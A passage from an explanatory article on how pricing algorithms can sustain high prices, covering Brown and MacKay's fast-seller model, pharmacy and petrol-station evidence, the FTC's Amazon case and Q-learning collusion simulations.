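The same thing happens with the shoe sellers. With instant reactions and full commitment, the fast seller does best by targeting a price of about 1.85 for itself and 2.05 for its rival. It then earns 0.425, more than it would by colluding (0.3375) or by undercutting a colluding rival. The slow seller earns 0.237, only slightly more than under competition. Buyers do slightly worse than under monopoly. Compared with a market with neither brand, they gain 0.321 per shopper, against 0.327 under monopoly and 0.715 under competition. More of them buy nothing, and some who prefer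 the slow seller's shoes buy the other brand because it is cheaper.

Brown and MacKay vary most of their assumptions. If the rival cares about future profits, the same outcome remains an equilibrium but is no longer the only one. If the algorithm matches the rival's price instead of choosing the most profitable reply, and reacts instantly, both sellers charge exactly the collusive price. With ten slow rivals, prices are still 18 per cent above the competitive level.

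The slow seller doesn't have to know that it faces an algorithm. Brown and MacKay also consider a rival that experiments with its price and moves it in whichever direction raises profit. Whenever this rival tries a lower price, the algorithm quickly lowers its own, so the rival gains few customers. To the rival, it looks as though buyers hardly respond to price cuts. In the linear example, an α of 0.5 raises the price that seems best to the rival from 1.00 to 1.33. The algorithm cannot push the rival above the collusive price in this variant, because its reply is proportional to the rival's price. Two learning programs that update at different times need separate analysis, because neither follows a fixed rule.

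Commitment is the assumption that most needs evidence. Brown and MacKay point to advertisements for repricing software that customers can "set and forget", and to firms that rarely change their pricing rules. But a firm that leaves a rule alone because it works well enough might still rewrite it if it saw a chance to make a large, quick profit.

### Evidence from pharmacies and petrol stations

Some retailers change prices much more often than others. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) begins with hourly prices for allergy medicines at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens from April 2018 to October 2019. Two of the five, which the study does not identify individually, changed prices at any hour of the day. Another changed them only in the early morning, and the remaining two only once a week, just after midnight on Sunday.

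The fast retailers also reacted to the slow ones. In the three days after one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the fastest retailer made 13 per cent more price changes to the same product than usual, and the second fastest made 34 per cent more. The comparison with weeks in which the slow retailer did not change its price makes a shared shock, such as a jump in demand, a less likely explanation. The reaction mostly came within 48 to 72 hours, which does not require machine speed. Against a rival that reprices once a week, that delay still gives an α of about 0.6 to 0.7. In the logit example, that would be more than enough to make undercutting unprofitable.

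Slower retailers charged more for identical products. Compared with the fastest, the daily retailer charged about 10 per cent more and the weekly retailers about 30 per cent more. The model predicts this pattern, but the five firms also differ in other ways, including costs, delivery and customer loyalty. Brown and MacKay estimate that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5 per cent and profits by 10 per cent. Both estimates compare the observed market with a simulated one in which all five firms set prices at the same time, so their accuracy depends on the model's.

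The settlement of the Australian petrol case provides a better test, because it made one firm slower while the others stayed fast. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) studies the effects in Melbourne. Coles, the largest of the five retailers, agreed to leave the Informed Sources platform for five years, while the other four stayed. According to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026), Informed Sources then sent people to record prices at three quarters of Coles's stations once a day. Its remaining subscribers could therefore still follow the prices of Coles, which could no longer follow theirs as closely.

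The ACCC had hoped for more competition, but the margin between price and cost rose by 5.9 Australian cents per litre at Coles and by 3.4 cents at its rivals, an increase that Byrne and colleagues put at roughly 50 per cent. Coles changed its prices less often and lost a third of its market share, but its profit rose by 4 per cent. Its rivals' profits rose by 38 to 77 per cent. Together the retailers gained an estimated 33 million Australian dollars a year.

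Byrne and colleagues explain this by commitment through ignorance. A retailer that cannot see its rivals' cuts cannot respond to them, so its price stays high and the others can raise theirs while staying below it. The order of prices, market shares and profits fits this account well, and the researchers use daily data to trace the change to the days around the settlement. But this is one event in one city, and Coles may have had other reasons to change its strategy. If the retailers had previously coordinated through the platform, the market was also not competitive to begin with. The study does not show that pricing software was responsible, since what changed was access to information. The ACCC had retained two of the researchers for the case, and 7-Eleven, one of the retailers, had retained a third.

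The two studies support the claim that unequal speed is associated with higher prices, but neither shows a firm deliberately using its speed to push a rival's price up.

### The case against Amazon

In September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, and a coalition of states sued Amazon. As Brown and MacKay note, the FTC cites Amazon's estimate that it can detect a price change for thousands of its most popular products almost anywhere on the internet within hours. The FTC also alleges that Amazon responds automatically. IBTimes UK's *Shopping Elsewhere Will Not Save You* describes one example from the case, in which the retailer Jet.com gave up its low-price strategy within months of its launch. If Amazon matches every price cut a discounter makes, the discounter gains few customers by cutting prices, much like the slow seller in Brown and MacKay's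 model.

The FTC also alleges that Amazon raised prices using a secret algorithm, code-named Project Nessie, to pick products where it predicted that other online shops would follow an increase. The FTC says this took more than a billion dollars from American households, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Amazon Fails to Secure Early Victory in California Antitrust Case*. Amazon says that it stopped using the tool years ago and that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" it. According to Amazon, the tool was meant to stop the company's own price matching from driving prices down to unsustainable levels.

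The two accounts are closer than they seem. If two programs each match or undercut the other, prices can spiral downwards, and a tool that stops the spiral will raise them. By the benchmark used here, a tool that raises prices from below cost does harm only if it takes them above the competitive level. To judge whether it did, a court would need to estimate what each product's price would have been without the tool. Nessie, as the FTC describes it, also relies on rivals that follow willingly. This makes it closer to price leadership than to coercion, in which the slow seller raises its price because the alternative is worse.

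In autumn 2024, Judge John Chun in Seattle let the FTC's case proceed but dismissed some of the states' claims (Fortune, 2024). New Jersey and Pennsylvania permanently lost their claims over the price-raising project in March 2025, according to Law360. The trial was first planned for October 2026 but is now due to begin on 29 March 2027 (MLex, *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*, 2025). In October 2026, the judge refused to delay it again (Koenig, *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*, 2026).

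A week later Amazon asked Judge Chun to drop the Nessie claims before the trial (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*). The FTC opposed the request. At a hearing on 4 December, economists for the two sides disagreed about the effects of Amazon's pricing policies (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Hearing Spotlights Economics Of FTC's Antitrust Suit*). Judge Chun will decide the case without a jury. As of that hearing, no court had tested either the billion-dollar figure or Amazon's explanation of the tool.

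## How learning algorithms come to punish price cuts

In Brown and MacKay's model, the fast seller's algorithm answers price cuts because its owner gave it a rule for doing so. A learning algorithm starts without one. The main evidence that it can still come to punish price cuts is a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues, though critics have since questioned almost every part of it.

### The experiment

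Calvano and colleagues let two Q-learning programs compete in the shoe sellers' market, with the same demand, unit cost and benchmark prices. In each round, both programs choose at the same time from 15 evenly spaced prices. These range from 1.43, slightly below the competitive price, to 1.97, slightly above the monopoly price, according to *Artificial Collusion*, a critique of the experiment by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022). Each program remembers only the two prices from the previous round, so it can face 225 situations. The discount factor δ is 0.95.

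Calvano and colleagues varied the learning rate α from 0.025 to 0.25 and β, which sets how fast exploration declines, from 0 to 0.00002. They ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of α and β. A session ended when neither program's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions met this condition, after about 400,000 rounds with little exploration and several million with a lot. The average collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on α and β.

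With α at 0.15 and β at 0.000004, the index averaged 0.85. The two programs settled on the same constant price in 28 per cent of these sessions, charged constant but different prices in another 37 per cent, and cycled through prices in the rest, mostly over two rounds. In half of the sessions, each program's strategy was the best possible response to the other's. When it wasn't, it usually came close. The average loss was 0.2 per cent of the attainable profit, so the programs had little to gain from undercutting.

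The high prices also largely disappeared when punishment could not work. In this experiment, programs without memory priced almost competitively, although other memoryless learners can end up at high prices. With δ at 0.35, just below the 0.39 that the grim trigger requires, the index was 0.16. Up to 0.12 of that could come from rounding, because the 15 available prices do not include the exact competitive price.

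Other changes to the market weakened the result less:

| Market | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's unit cost is 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.76 |
| Demand varies strongly at random | 0.70 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |

The index falls with more sellers partly because learning gets harder, since a third seller increases the table from 3,375 cells to about 50,000. When Calvano and colleagues gave three programs more time to explore, the index rose to about 0.75.

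### A forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues forced a price cut to see whether the programs would punish it. Once a session had settled, they overrode one program for a single round and made it cut its price to whatever would earn it the most in that round. The other program kept following the strategy it had learned, and the first went back to its own learned strategy in the next round.

When both programs have settled on 1.78, the logit formula gives each a profit of 0.323 a round, and a program that cuts its price to about 1.61 earns an extra 0.032 in that round. In the next round, the other program lowers its own price by about 13 per cent, to 1.54. The program that made the cut also keeps its price low, charging slightly more than 1.54 on average, even though its rival's last price was still high. Its table therefore already reflects the coming response. With both prices near 1.54,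 each program earns about 0.073 less than it did at 1.78. Prices then climb gradually and usually return to their old level within five to seven rounds. Over the whole episode, the cut reduces the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent. Across all sessions, the response made the cut unprofitable more than 95 per cent of the time.

Calvano and colleagues never observed a grim trigger, a strategy that responds to a single price cut with permanently low prices. Programs often cut their prices by chance while exploring, so two programs using this strategy would soon be stuck at low prices.

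It is less clear that the response is a punishment in the strict sense of a reply that costs the punisher money. The most profitable answer to a price of 1.61 is about 1.53, so an ordinary competitor would have responded in almost the same way. But an ordinary competitor would adjust its answer to the size of the cut. Its best reply is about 1.59 to a price of 1.74 and about 1.45 to a price of 1.43, whereas the programs answer all cuts from 1.78 with roughly 1.54. An ordinary competitor would also have no reason to return to 1.78 afterwards, since undercutting that price is still profitable in any single round.

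### How retaliation gets into the table

Den Boer and colleagues make the learning process easier to follow by allowing only two prices, 1.473 and 1.925. Each program then has just four situations to distinguish, because each of the two sellers charged either the low or the high price in the previous round.

At first both programs choose at random, so neither one's price affects what the other does next. The low price then earns more than the high price, whether the rival's price is high (0.368 instead of 0.3375) or low (0.223 instead of 0.118). Both tables come to favour the low price in all four situations, so the programs compete.

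Occasionally both programs try the high price in the same round by chance. If both charge it again in the next round, each earns 0.3375 and raises the estimate in its table for charging the high price after both have charged it. If only one does, it earns 0.118 and lowers its estimate. After the programs have repeated the high price together enough times by chance, both rate it as the best choice in that situation and keep charging it without relying on chance.

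The tables may still favour the low price in the other three situations, as they did at the start. If so, when one program cuts its price by chance, both charge the low price in the next round. This retaliation is left over from the competitive phase. The programs had to learn to charge the high price, but the response that deters price cuts was already in their tables.

With only this exception, a single accidental cut would leave both sellers at the low price until the next coincidence, which is the grim trigger. If the tables also come to favour the high price after two low ones, the sellers recover after one round. Game theorists call this strategy win-stay, lose-shift. When both programs follow it and have stopped exploring, the long-run values at a δ of 0.95 are:

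| Prices in the previous round | Value of charging 1.925 | Value of charging 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1.925 | 6.75 | 6.67 |
| One 1.925, the other 1.473 | 6.42 | 6.64 |
| Both 1.473 | 6.75 | 6.67 |

When a rival has just undercut a program, the program earns more by charging 1.473, because the rival is about to charge 1.473 too and both will then return to the high price. Each program maximises its own profit given the other's table, and together the two tables make a price cut unprofitable.

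This outcome is far from certain. In 1,000 simulations by den Boer and colleagues, both programs ended up playing win-stay, lose-shift in 41 per cent of runs and grim trigger in 2.4 per cent. Another 3.6 per cent ended in permanent competition. The remaining 53 per cent ended with strategies that were not best responses to each other, although prices could still be high.

Timing is part of the reason, because the programs have to happen to try the high price together after it has become sustainable but before they stop exploring. While a rival still sets many of its prices at random, it cannot reliably reward or punish anything. Den Boer and colleagues prove that with enough random pricing, the only equilibrium is a competitive one. In the two-price market, win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium once each program picks at random in fewer than 29 per cent of rounds. By then, both programs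 explore the high price together in only about 2 per cent of rounds, and this share keeps falling.

### Sellers who take turns

Real sellers rarely change their prices at the same moment. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) let two Q-learning programs take turns, each reacting to its rival's current price. With only a few prices to choose from, they often reached an equilibrium with a reward-punishment scheme. With more prices, they increasingly moved in cycles, undercutting each other step by step until one jumped back to a high price. Klein notes that petrol prices often follow such cycles. Average prices were still above the competitive level, but the cycles were generally not an equilibrium, so at least one program could have done better by changing its strategy.

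Turn-taking may have helped the programs collude. Each seller has to keep its price for two turns, and Calvano and colleagues object that real software can change a price much sooner. Conjeaud and colleagues let programs update at random times instead. Collusion persisted if each program could see its rival's current price. If each program knew only its rival's average price since its own last update, they colluded only if they mostly updated at the same time.

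### What theory can say

Q-learning has no general guarantee of success against a rival that is also learning, but *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a more limited result. It applies to equilibria where each seller would lose by departing from its strategy in any situation, including those that never arise in normal play. If the programs' tables start close enough to the values for such an equilibrium, and the learning rate is small and shrinks with experience, the programs very probably stay there.

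If sellers are patient enough and remember enough rounds, equilibria of this kind can support almost any feasible profits above the minimum that a seller can secure against hostile rivals, including both monopoly and competitive profits. The theorem shows that a reward-punishment scheme can survive further learning, but not how likely programs are to find one. Calvano and colleagues' programs very rarely met the theorem's condition, because they had not learned the best response in all 225 situations.

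### Eight years of five-minute rounds

A session took 850,000 rounds on average when α and β were at the midpoint of the values Calvano and colleagues tried. At five minutes per round, that would be eight years.

Den Boer and colleagues find no easy way to shorten the learning time. When they made exploration decline ten times as fast in the two-price market, the share of simulations that ended with a punishing strategy fell from 46 to 16 per cent. At a hundred times as fast, it fell to 1 per cent. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales that don't matter for the firm's objective. With δ at 0.95, a profit earned after 100 rounds is worth 0.6 per cent of the same profit today, and one earned after 850,000 rounds is worth practically nothing.

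That calculation takes the simulation's discount factor, δ, literally. For a shop that reprices every five minutes, the true value of δ is almost 1, so high prices eight years away would still be worth something. But few shops would tolerate software that experimented for much of that time.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, even after accounting for the random prices at the start, which are above the competitive level on average and so raise the early index. They also expect firms to train software in simulations before using it, and their own sessions took only seconds of computing time. Millions of rounds could pass within days or hours in financial markets, though the shoe market is a poor model of financial markets.

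### Unfamiliar and unequal opponents

Training in a simulation helps only if the program can use what it learned against a different opponent. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing programs from different sessions and turning off random exploration. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so very little of the coordination carried over. The index then rose quickly, and the programs settled again in less than a tenth of the original time, though at a somewhat lower level than before. With five-minute rounds, settling again could still take months.

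Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn were more sceptical in 2022. Den Boer and colleagues report that the three found that collusion breaks down when programs apply strategies from a training environment to the market. The initial fall to 0.20 agrees with this, but the later recovery suggests that collusion depends on whether the programs keep learning after their owners deploy them.

*Artificial Collusion* raises a related objection. In the simulations, both firms use the same algorithm with the same settings and possible prices, and they start at the same moment. Firms might need an explicit agreement to arrange that.

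Some of these similarities seem unnecessary. The programs still reached high prices when one seller had half the other's costs, and Conjeaud and colleagues' programs reached them without updating simultaneously. Siegieda (2026) describes an extension of Klein's market, written with Zawisza, in which unequal memory made collusion more stable. But these studies all pair one Q-learning program with another, and Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that coordination may be harder between different kinds of algorithm. Sellers can also end up with the same program, without any agreement, by buying it from the same supplier.

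### Price wars after a price rise

If programs lower their prices after a rival's cut to deter cuts, they shouldn't react the same way when a rival raises its price. But Epivent and Lambin found that Q-learning programs punish price rises as well as cuts, even when the programs have settled below the competitive price, according to Conjeaud and colleagues' summary of the work. Den Boer and colleagues add that non-collusive strategies can also produce the price path seen after a forced cut.

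Calvano and colleagues' results are consistent with the programs having learned a general way to return to familiar prices after a disturbance, which they would need in a market where both sides keep experimenting. The programs responded to almost any departure from their usual prices by first moving to low prices and then climbing back, including when both prices changed at once. In 92 per cent of sessions, they eventually returned to their usual prices from every possible starting point.

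The response still makes undercutting unprofitable, whatever produced it. Stronger responses to a cut were also correlated with higher profits (0.76) across the different values of α and β. But Epivent and Lambin's finding undermines the idea that the punishment explains why prices are high in the first place. A response that penalises every change can hold prices at whatever level the programs happened to reach, even a low one, so their height depends on how the programs learned.

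### Better learners

Some evidence suggests that better algorithms compete harder. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had programs work out after each round what every price would have earned, including prices they had not charged, and update their estimates accordingly. Den Boer and colleagues report that prices then became competitive. According to Conjeaud and colleagues, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov found that more advanced algorithms earned more than Q-learning and did not collude. *Artificial Collusion* reports that the first alternative pricing rule tested also outperformed Q-learning. A firm that could earn more with another program would have little reason to keep using Q-learning.

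Calvano and colleagues can answer part of this criticism, because once their programs had settled, even a perfect opponent could have gained very little by switching to another strategy. They leave open whether an opponent could exploit the programs while they were still learning, which may be when a better algorithm gains its advantage. Abada and Lambin blame insufficient exploration for what they call "seemingly collusive outcomes", but Calvano and colleagues' programs tended to earn the most when they explored extensively, and only very large amounts of exploration reduced their profits.

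More sophisticated algorithms do not always restore competition. Conjeaud and colleagues cite work by Hettich that extends the result to more advanced algorithms, and Banerjee's deep-learning programs also ended with prices above the competitive level. The evidence so far doesn't support a general prediction about whether better software increases or reduces collusion.

### Petrol stations in Germany

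*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) looks for an effect in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it. *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022) points out that firms rarely disclose such information. The 2024 study therefore searched each station's price history for structural breaks (abrupt, lasting changes) in features typical of algorithmic pricing. Most occurred around the time the software became widely available.

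Comparing stations with and without a break could be misleading, because a station might buy software in response to local market changes that also affect its margin. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters as an instrument. They relied on the part of a station's adoption that its brand's decision could explain, which should depend less on local conditions.

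Adoption raised the margins of stations that had local competitors but not of stations without any. In the 2020 working-paper version, the average increase for stations with competitors was 9 per cent. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but they rose by 28 per cent when both did. A 28 per cent increase would raise a margin of 10 cents a litre to 12.8 cents. In the published study, the pattern was the same in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all of them adopted.

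This pattern makes some innocent explanations less likely. If the software merely lowered costs or predicted demand better, a station without competitors should benefit too, and so should a single adopter in a market with two stations. The lack of an effect with one adopter differs from Brown and MacKay's prediction that one fast seller is enough to raise prices. However, petrol stations often change their prices several times a day anyway, as Harrington (2024) notes, so the software may not have made a single adopter much faster than its rival.

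The study cannot show how the software produced the higher margins. The algorithms might have learned to punish price cuts, failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable, or followed rules that a programmer wrote. Harrington adds that many German stations used software from one supplier, a2i Systems, so two adopters in the same town may have run the same program. Clark and Ershov, two of the study's four authors, write only that adoption "may have softened competition".

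The stations did not repeat Calvano and colleagues' experiment in real time, because a station that changes its price ten times a day would need more than 230 years to complete 850,000 rounds. If the software did learn to collude, it must have learned much faster than Q-learning or done most of its learning before the stations started using it.

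## How prices stay high without any punishment

Programs that remember no past prices cannot punish a price cut, but pairs of them can still end up charging high prices. Sometimes both make the same learning error and underestimate how profitable undercutting is. In other cases, one program learns without error and its rival exploits how it learns.

### Two learners with the same blind spot

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, use a simpler market than the shoe sellers'. Two firms sell identical goods that cost nothing to produce, and each can charge either 0.5 or 2. Buyers go to the cheaper firm, and if the prices are equal, the firms split the sales evenly. Total demand is 3 minus the lower price. Each firm earns 1 if both charge the high price and 0.625 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 1.25 and the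 other earns nothing. Each firm therefore earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does.

Both firms use Q-learning without memory, so each firm's table has only two cells, one for each price. Suppose the programs give no weight to future profits and have a learning rate of 0.1, so the estimate for the price just charged moves a tenth of the way towards the profit just earned, and the other estimate stays the same. In the example below, both have been charging 2 for a long time, and seller A then tries 0.5 by chance.

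| Round | A's price | B's price | A's estimate for 0.5 | A's estimate for 2 | B's estimate for 0.5 | B's estimate for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.007 | 1.000 | 0.920 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.891 | 0.910 |

After round 1, A and B both estimate that the low price will earn more, A because it has just earned 1.25 at that price and B because it has just earned nothing at the high one. Both charge 0.5 in round 2, earn 0.625 and lower their estimates for that price. Neither changes its estimate for the high price of 2, which still largely reflects what it earned when both charged that price, so in round 3 both charge 2 again.

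B has no information about what A charged, so its move in round 2 only looks like retaliation. B would have made the same move if demand had collapsed for a round.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The programs experiment independently, but their estimates become correlated because each firm's profit depends on both prices. The programs leave the high price and return to it at about the same times, so they rarely get data showing that it earns nothing against a rival charging 0.5.

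More exploration would correct the error, but the amount needed can be large. Banchio and Mantegazza calculate it for a game in which two players each have two dollars and can put them into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players share it equally. Keeping the money always pays more, but programs can learn to cooperate unless the share of rounds in which they choose at random is at least

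1 − √((2 − g)/g)

If g is 1.8, that is two thirds. Studies of Q-learning in games usually use a tenth or less. The formula comes from an approximation in which learning steps are tiny and both programs start with the same estimates. With different starting estimates, the behaviour becomes chaotic, but the approximation still predicts fairly well how often simulated programs cooperate.

Prices stay high because the programs learn about their two prices at very different speeds. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a program that updates all its estimates at the same rate will learn to prefer the low price in games like this one, whatever algorithm its rival uses, as long as the rival keeps exploring a little. A program can do this by calculating after each round what every other price would have earned. While both firms charge 0.5, such a program would cut its estimate for 2 by a tenth each round.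 Its estimate for 0.5 would fall more slowly and never below 0.625, so the program would not go back to the high price.

This explains why Asker, Fershtman and Pakes saw competitive prices when their programs updated every estimate in this way. A firm needs to know both the demand curve and its rival's price to do the calculation exactly. But Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, reports that collusion in those simulations fell substantially even when the programs knew only that demand falls as the price rises.

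### How long the error lasts

If programs without memory keep exploring, their high prices should eventually disappear. Xu and Zhao (2026), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove this for markets in which the cheapest seller wins all the buyers. A single exploratory move by either seller can dislodge any pair of matching high prices, and a chain of such moves leads down to the competitive price. Leaving the competitive price takes at least two exploratory moves at nearly the same time. As exploration becomes rarer, the programs spend a larger share of their time at the competitive price in the long run.

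Reaching the long-run outcome can take an extremely long time, because exploration also leads programs to overvalue bad prices. Suppose the two firms could also charge 0.2 and δ is 0.95. If both charge 2 forever, each firm's profits are worth 1/0.05, or 20. A program that tries 0.2 once earns 0.56 in that round, then moves its estimate for 0.2 towards 0.56 + 0.95 × 20, or 19.56. That value is accurate for trying 0.2 once and then returning to 2, but charging 0.2 in every round would be worth at most 11.2.

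When the programs later start to undercut each other, the one with the lower price earns far less from it than it had estimated. It abandons that price, and both sellers jump back to higher ones. Each round of undercutting lowers some inflated estimates, and further exploration raises them again.

Xu and Zhao approximate this back and forth as a random walk. Suppose the competitive price is 50 steps away, and each exploratory move takes the programs one step closer with probability 0.3 and one step further away with probability 0.2. On average they need about 480 moves to reach it. If the probabilities are swapped, they need about 19 billion. A high discount factor (δ) lengthens the walk and worsens the odds of moving closer, and in the simulations convergence time grew faster than exponentially as δ rose. When Xu and Zhao stopped only one of the programs from trying unprofitable prices,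 the odds improved enough for prices to become competitive within a manageable time.

Xu and Zhao describe spontaneous coupling as "the appearance rather than the essence" of the phenomenon, since the programs' estimates can be moving towards competition while prices cycle. The two analyses are compatible because Banchio and Mantegazza let the learning steps shrink and keep the exploration rate fixed, whereas Xu and Zhao do the reverse. The rule for exploring also matters. Dolgopolov shows that cooperation can survive indefinitely in a game with two choices if the programs try an option less often the worse it looks.

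Xu and Zhao take the exploration rate as given, but a firm can set it. Conjeaud lets two firms choose their programs' exploration rates to maximise long-run average profit and finds that both earn more than the competitive profit in every equilibrium. A firm can always choose a program that never explores. If its rival's program explores, the non-exploring program settles on the competitive price and earns more whenever the rival tries a higher price. If neither program explores, both firms still earn more than the competitive profit.

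In simulations, the firms chose more exploration than would have maximized their joint profit, because a program that explores more learns sooner that undercutting is profitable. This weakened the collusion but did not eliminate it. Part of the guaranteed profit comes from a rival's random high prices, so a profit slightly above the competitive level is weak evidence of coupling.

### Sellers who change prices at different times

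Spontaneous coupling happens only if both sellers return to the high price together. Suppose A could change its price in round 3 of the example but B could not. A would earn nothing at a price of 2, so its estimate of what it earns at that price would drop to 0.9, and it would go back to charging 0.5. After five such failures, the estimate would be below 0.625, the least A ever earns at the low price, and A would charge 2 only when exploring.

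Conjeaud and colleagues tested how much this matters in their simulations of the shoe sellers' market with random update times. When one program changes its price, the other changes its own at the same moment with probability q. The programs always update together when q is 1 and independently when q is 0. The researchers combined different values of q with three levels of information about the rival's price.

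| What the program knows | Always together (q = 1) | Independently (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | High prices if exploration is rare | Roughly competitive prices |
| The rival's average price since the program's own last change | High prices and punishment of price cuts | Hardly any punishment, and an index barely above that of programs that price at random |
| The rival's current price | High prices and punishment of price cuts | Still high prices and punishment of price cuts |

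The programs without information chose from 20 prices. Rounding to those prices can produce a collusion index of up to 0.043 even under competition, and the programs were close to that level at low values of q.

To check the explanation, Conjeaud and colleagues had two such programs choose between a high and a low price over 100,000 simultaneous updates. The programs alternated between phases of high and low prices, as in the example. When the researchers then set q to 0, the estimates fell steadily, and the programs soon charged the low price most of the time.

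To test whether the better-informed programs punished price cuts, the researchers forced some cuts and compared the programs' reactions with those of untrained programs. Knowing the rival's current price probably helped because it shows whether the rival has just undercut, which an average can hide. The evidence is thinner than in the original experiment by Calvano and colleagues, which ran a thousand sessions per setting, while this one ran ten.

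Conjeaud and colleagues conclude that coupling is unlikely in retail, where shops change prices for their own reasons, such as low stock. Repeated auctions are more vulnerable because all bidders act at the same moment. However, q need not be low in a market with fast software. The researchers note that it can also represent how efficiently a program detects and responds to a rival's price change. A shop whose software reprices within seconds of every change by a competitor moves almost in step with that competitor. A surge in demand that reaches both shops at once has a similar effect.

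### Sellers who leave rivals out of the demand model

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) studies "oblivious" sellers, whose software estimates demand as though they had no competitor. In one example, production costs nothing and seller 1's average sales are 2.5 − p₁ + 0.4p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the two sellers' prices. The competitive price is 1.56, and the price that maximises joint profit is 2.08.

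An oblivious seller fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales. Let r be the amount by which the rival's price has tended to rise when the seller's own price rose by 1. The slope of the line is then −1 + 0.4r, when the true effect of the seller's own price is −1. If r is 1, the seller thinks that raising its price by 0.10 costs it 0.06 in sales. It would really lose 0.10 if the rival stayed put. When both sellers make this error to the same degree, their price settles at

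p = 2.5 / (1.6 − 0.4r)

The price is at the competitive level if r is 0, 1.79 if r is 0.5, and at the full collusive level if r is 1. If r is negative, the price falls below the competitive level. The error can therefore hurt or help buyers, depending on how the sellers' past prices happened to move.

Cooper and colleagues found this continuum of possible outcomes in 2015 for sellers who face no random changes in demand and do not experiment. Work by Hansen, Misra and Pai from 2021 suggests how r could get close to 1. Banchio and Mantegazza attribute the persistently high prices in those simulations to coordinated experiments. Two identical programs that contain no random element and start from the same point will test the same prices at the same moments, so neither ever gets data on what it would gain by charging less than the other.

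Wu and Zeevi add random demand and deliberate experiments. If both sellers experiment less and less over time, their average prices settle at a level that depends on chance. When the sellers reduced their experiments at the same rate, prices in most simulated markets ended up above the competitive level. When one seller experimented much more than the other, prices clustered near the competitive level.

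The seller that experiments more has an advantage, because most of the variation in its price is then unrelated to its rival's and its estimates become accurate. Each seller therefore has a reason to experiment more than the other. If both keep experimenting indefinitely, prices converge to the competitive level and the experiments keep costing them money. A seller that includes its rivals' prices in its model avoids that permanent cost and earns more than one that ignores them. Wu and Zeevi conclude that ignoring competitors is not a reliable way to collude.

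That is a good argument against choosing ignorance as a strategy, but it applies less to firms that leave out rivals' prices because they are expensive to collect, or that test a few prices when they install the software and then stop. Wu and Zeevi cite work by Baek and colleagues in which prices can stay above the competitive level when firms experiment only at the start. Trading programs in financial markets can make the same kind of error.

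### A good learner and a rival that exploits it

The errors described so far would disappear if the programs learned well enough. But *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can stay high even if one seller has an excellent learning algorithm.

Regret is how much more a program would have earned, in hindsight, by following a given alternative rule. Here the rule is to charge the single best price in every round:

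regret = max over p of Σ π(p, qₜ) − Σ π(pₜ, qₜ)

where pₜ is the program's price in round t, qₜ is the rival's, π is the resulting profit, and the sums run over all rounds. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever the rival does. Many computer scientists consider this a reasonable standard for software in competitive markets, and some have proposed a stricter form of it as an audit test.

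In the model, buyers always buy from the cheaper of two sellers, at any price up to 1. Costs are zero, so the monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to zero. One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm. The other, the optimiser, draws its price at random from the same distribution in every round, regardless of what the learner does, so it cannot threaten the learner.

Suppose the optimiser picks any price between 0 and 1 with equal probability. A learner that charges p wins a fraction 1 − p of rounds and earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 0.5. The no-regret guarantee means the learner charges about 0.5 in nearly all rounds. On average, the learner earns 0.25 per round, the optimiser earns 0.125, and buyers pay 0.375. Competition would bring the price down almost to zero.

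The optimiser can do better with a more careful distribution. Suppose that, for every price p between c and 1, it charges more than p in a share c/p of rounds. The learner then earns an average of p × c/p, or c, per round at any of these prices. If c is 0.37, the learner wins 74 per cent of rounds at a price of 0.5 and 41 per cent at 0.9, but earns the same at both, so it gains nothing by cutting its price. A slight adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The optimiser then earns c × ln(1/c), which is highest when c is 1/e, or about 0.37. At that value, each seller earns about 0.37 and buyers pay about 0.74 on average, almost three quarters of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues find nearly the same values numerically for grids of up to 200 prices.

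The learner has no reason to change, since its rival won't respond to anything it does. The optimiser could earn almost 1 in a single round by slightly undercutting the learner. But if it did so regularly, lower prices would become more profitable for the learner, which would then cut its price too. The optimiser is therefore deterred by the learner's ordinary search for profit, which costs the learner nothing and isn't aimed at anyone.

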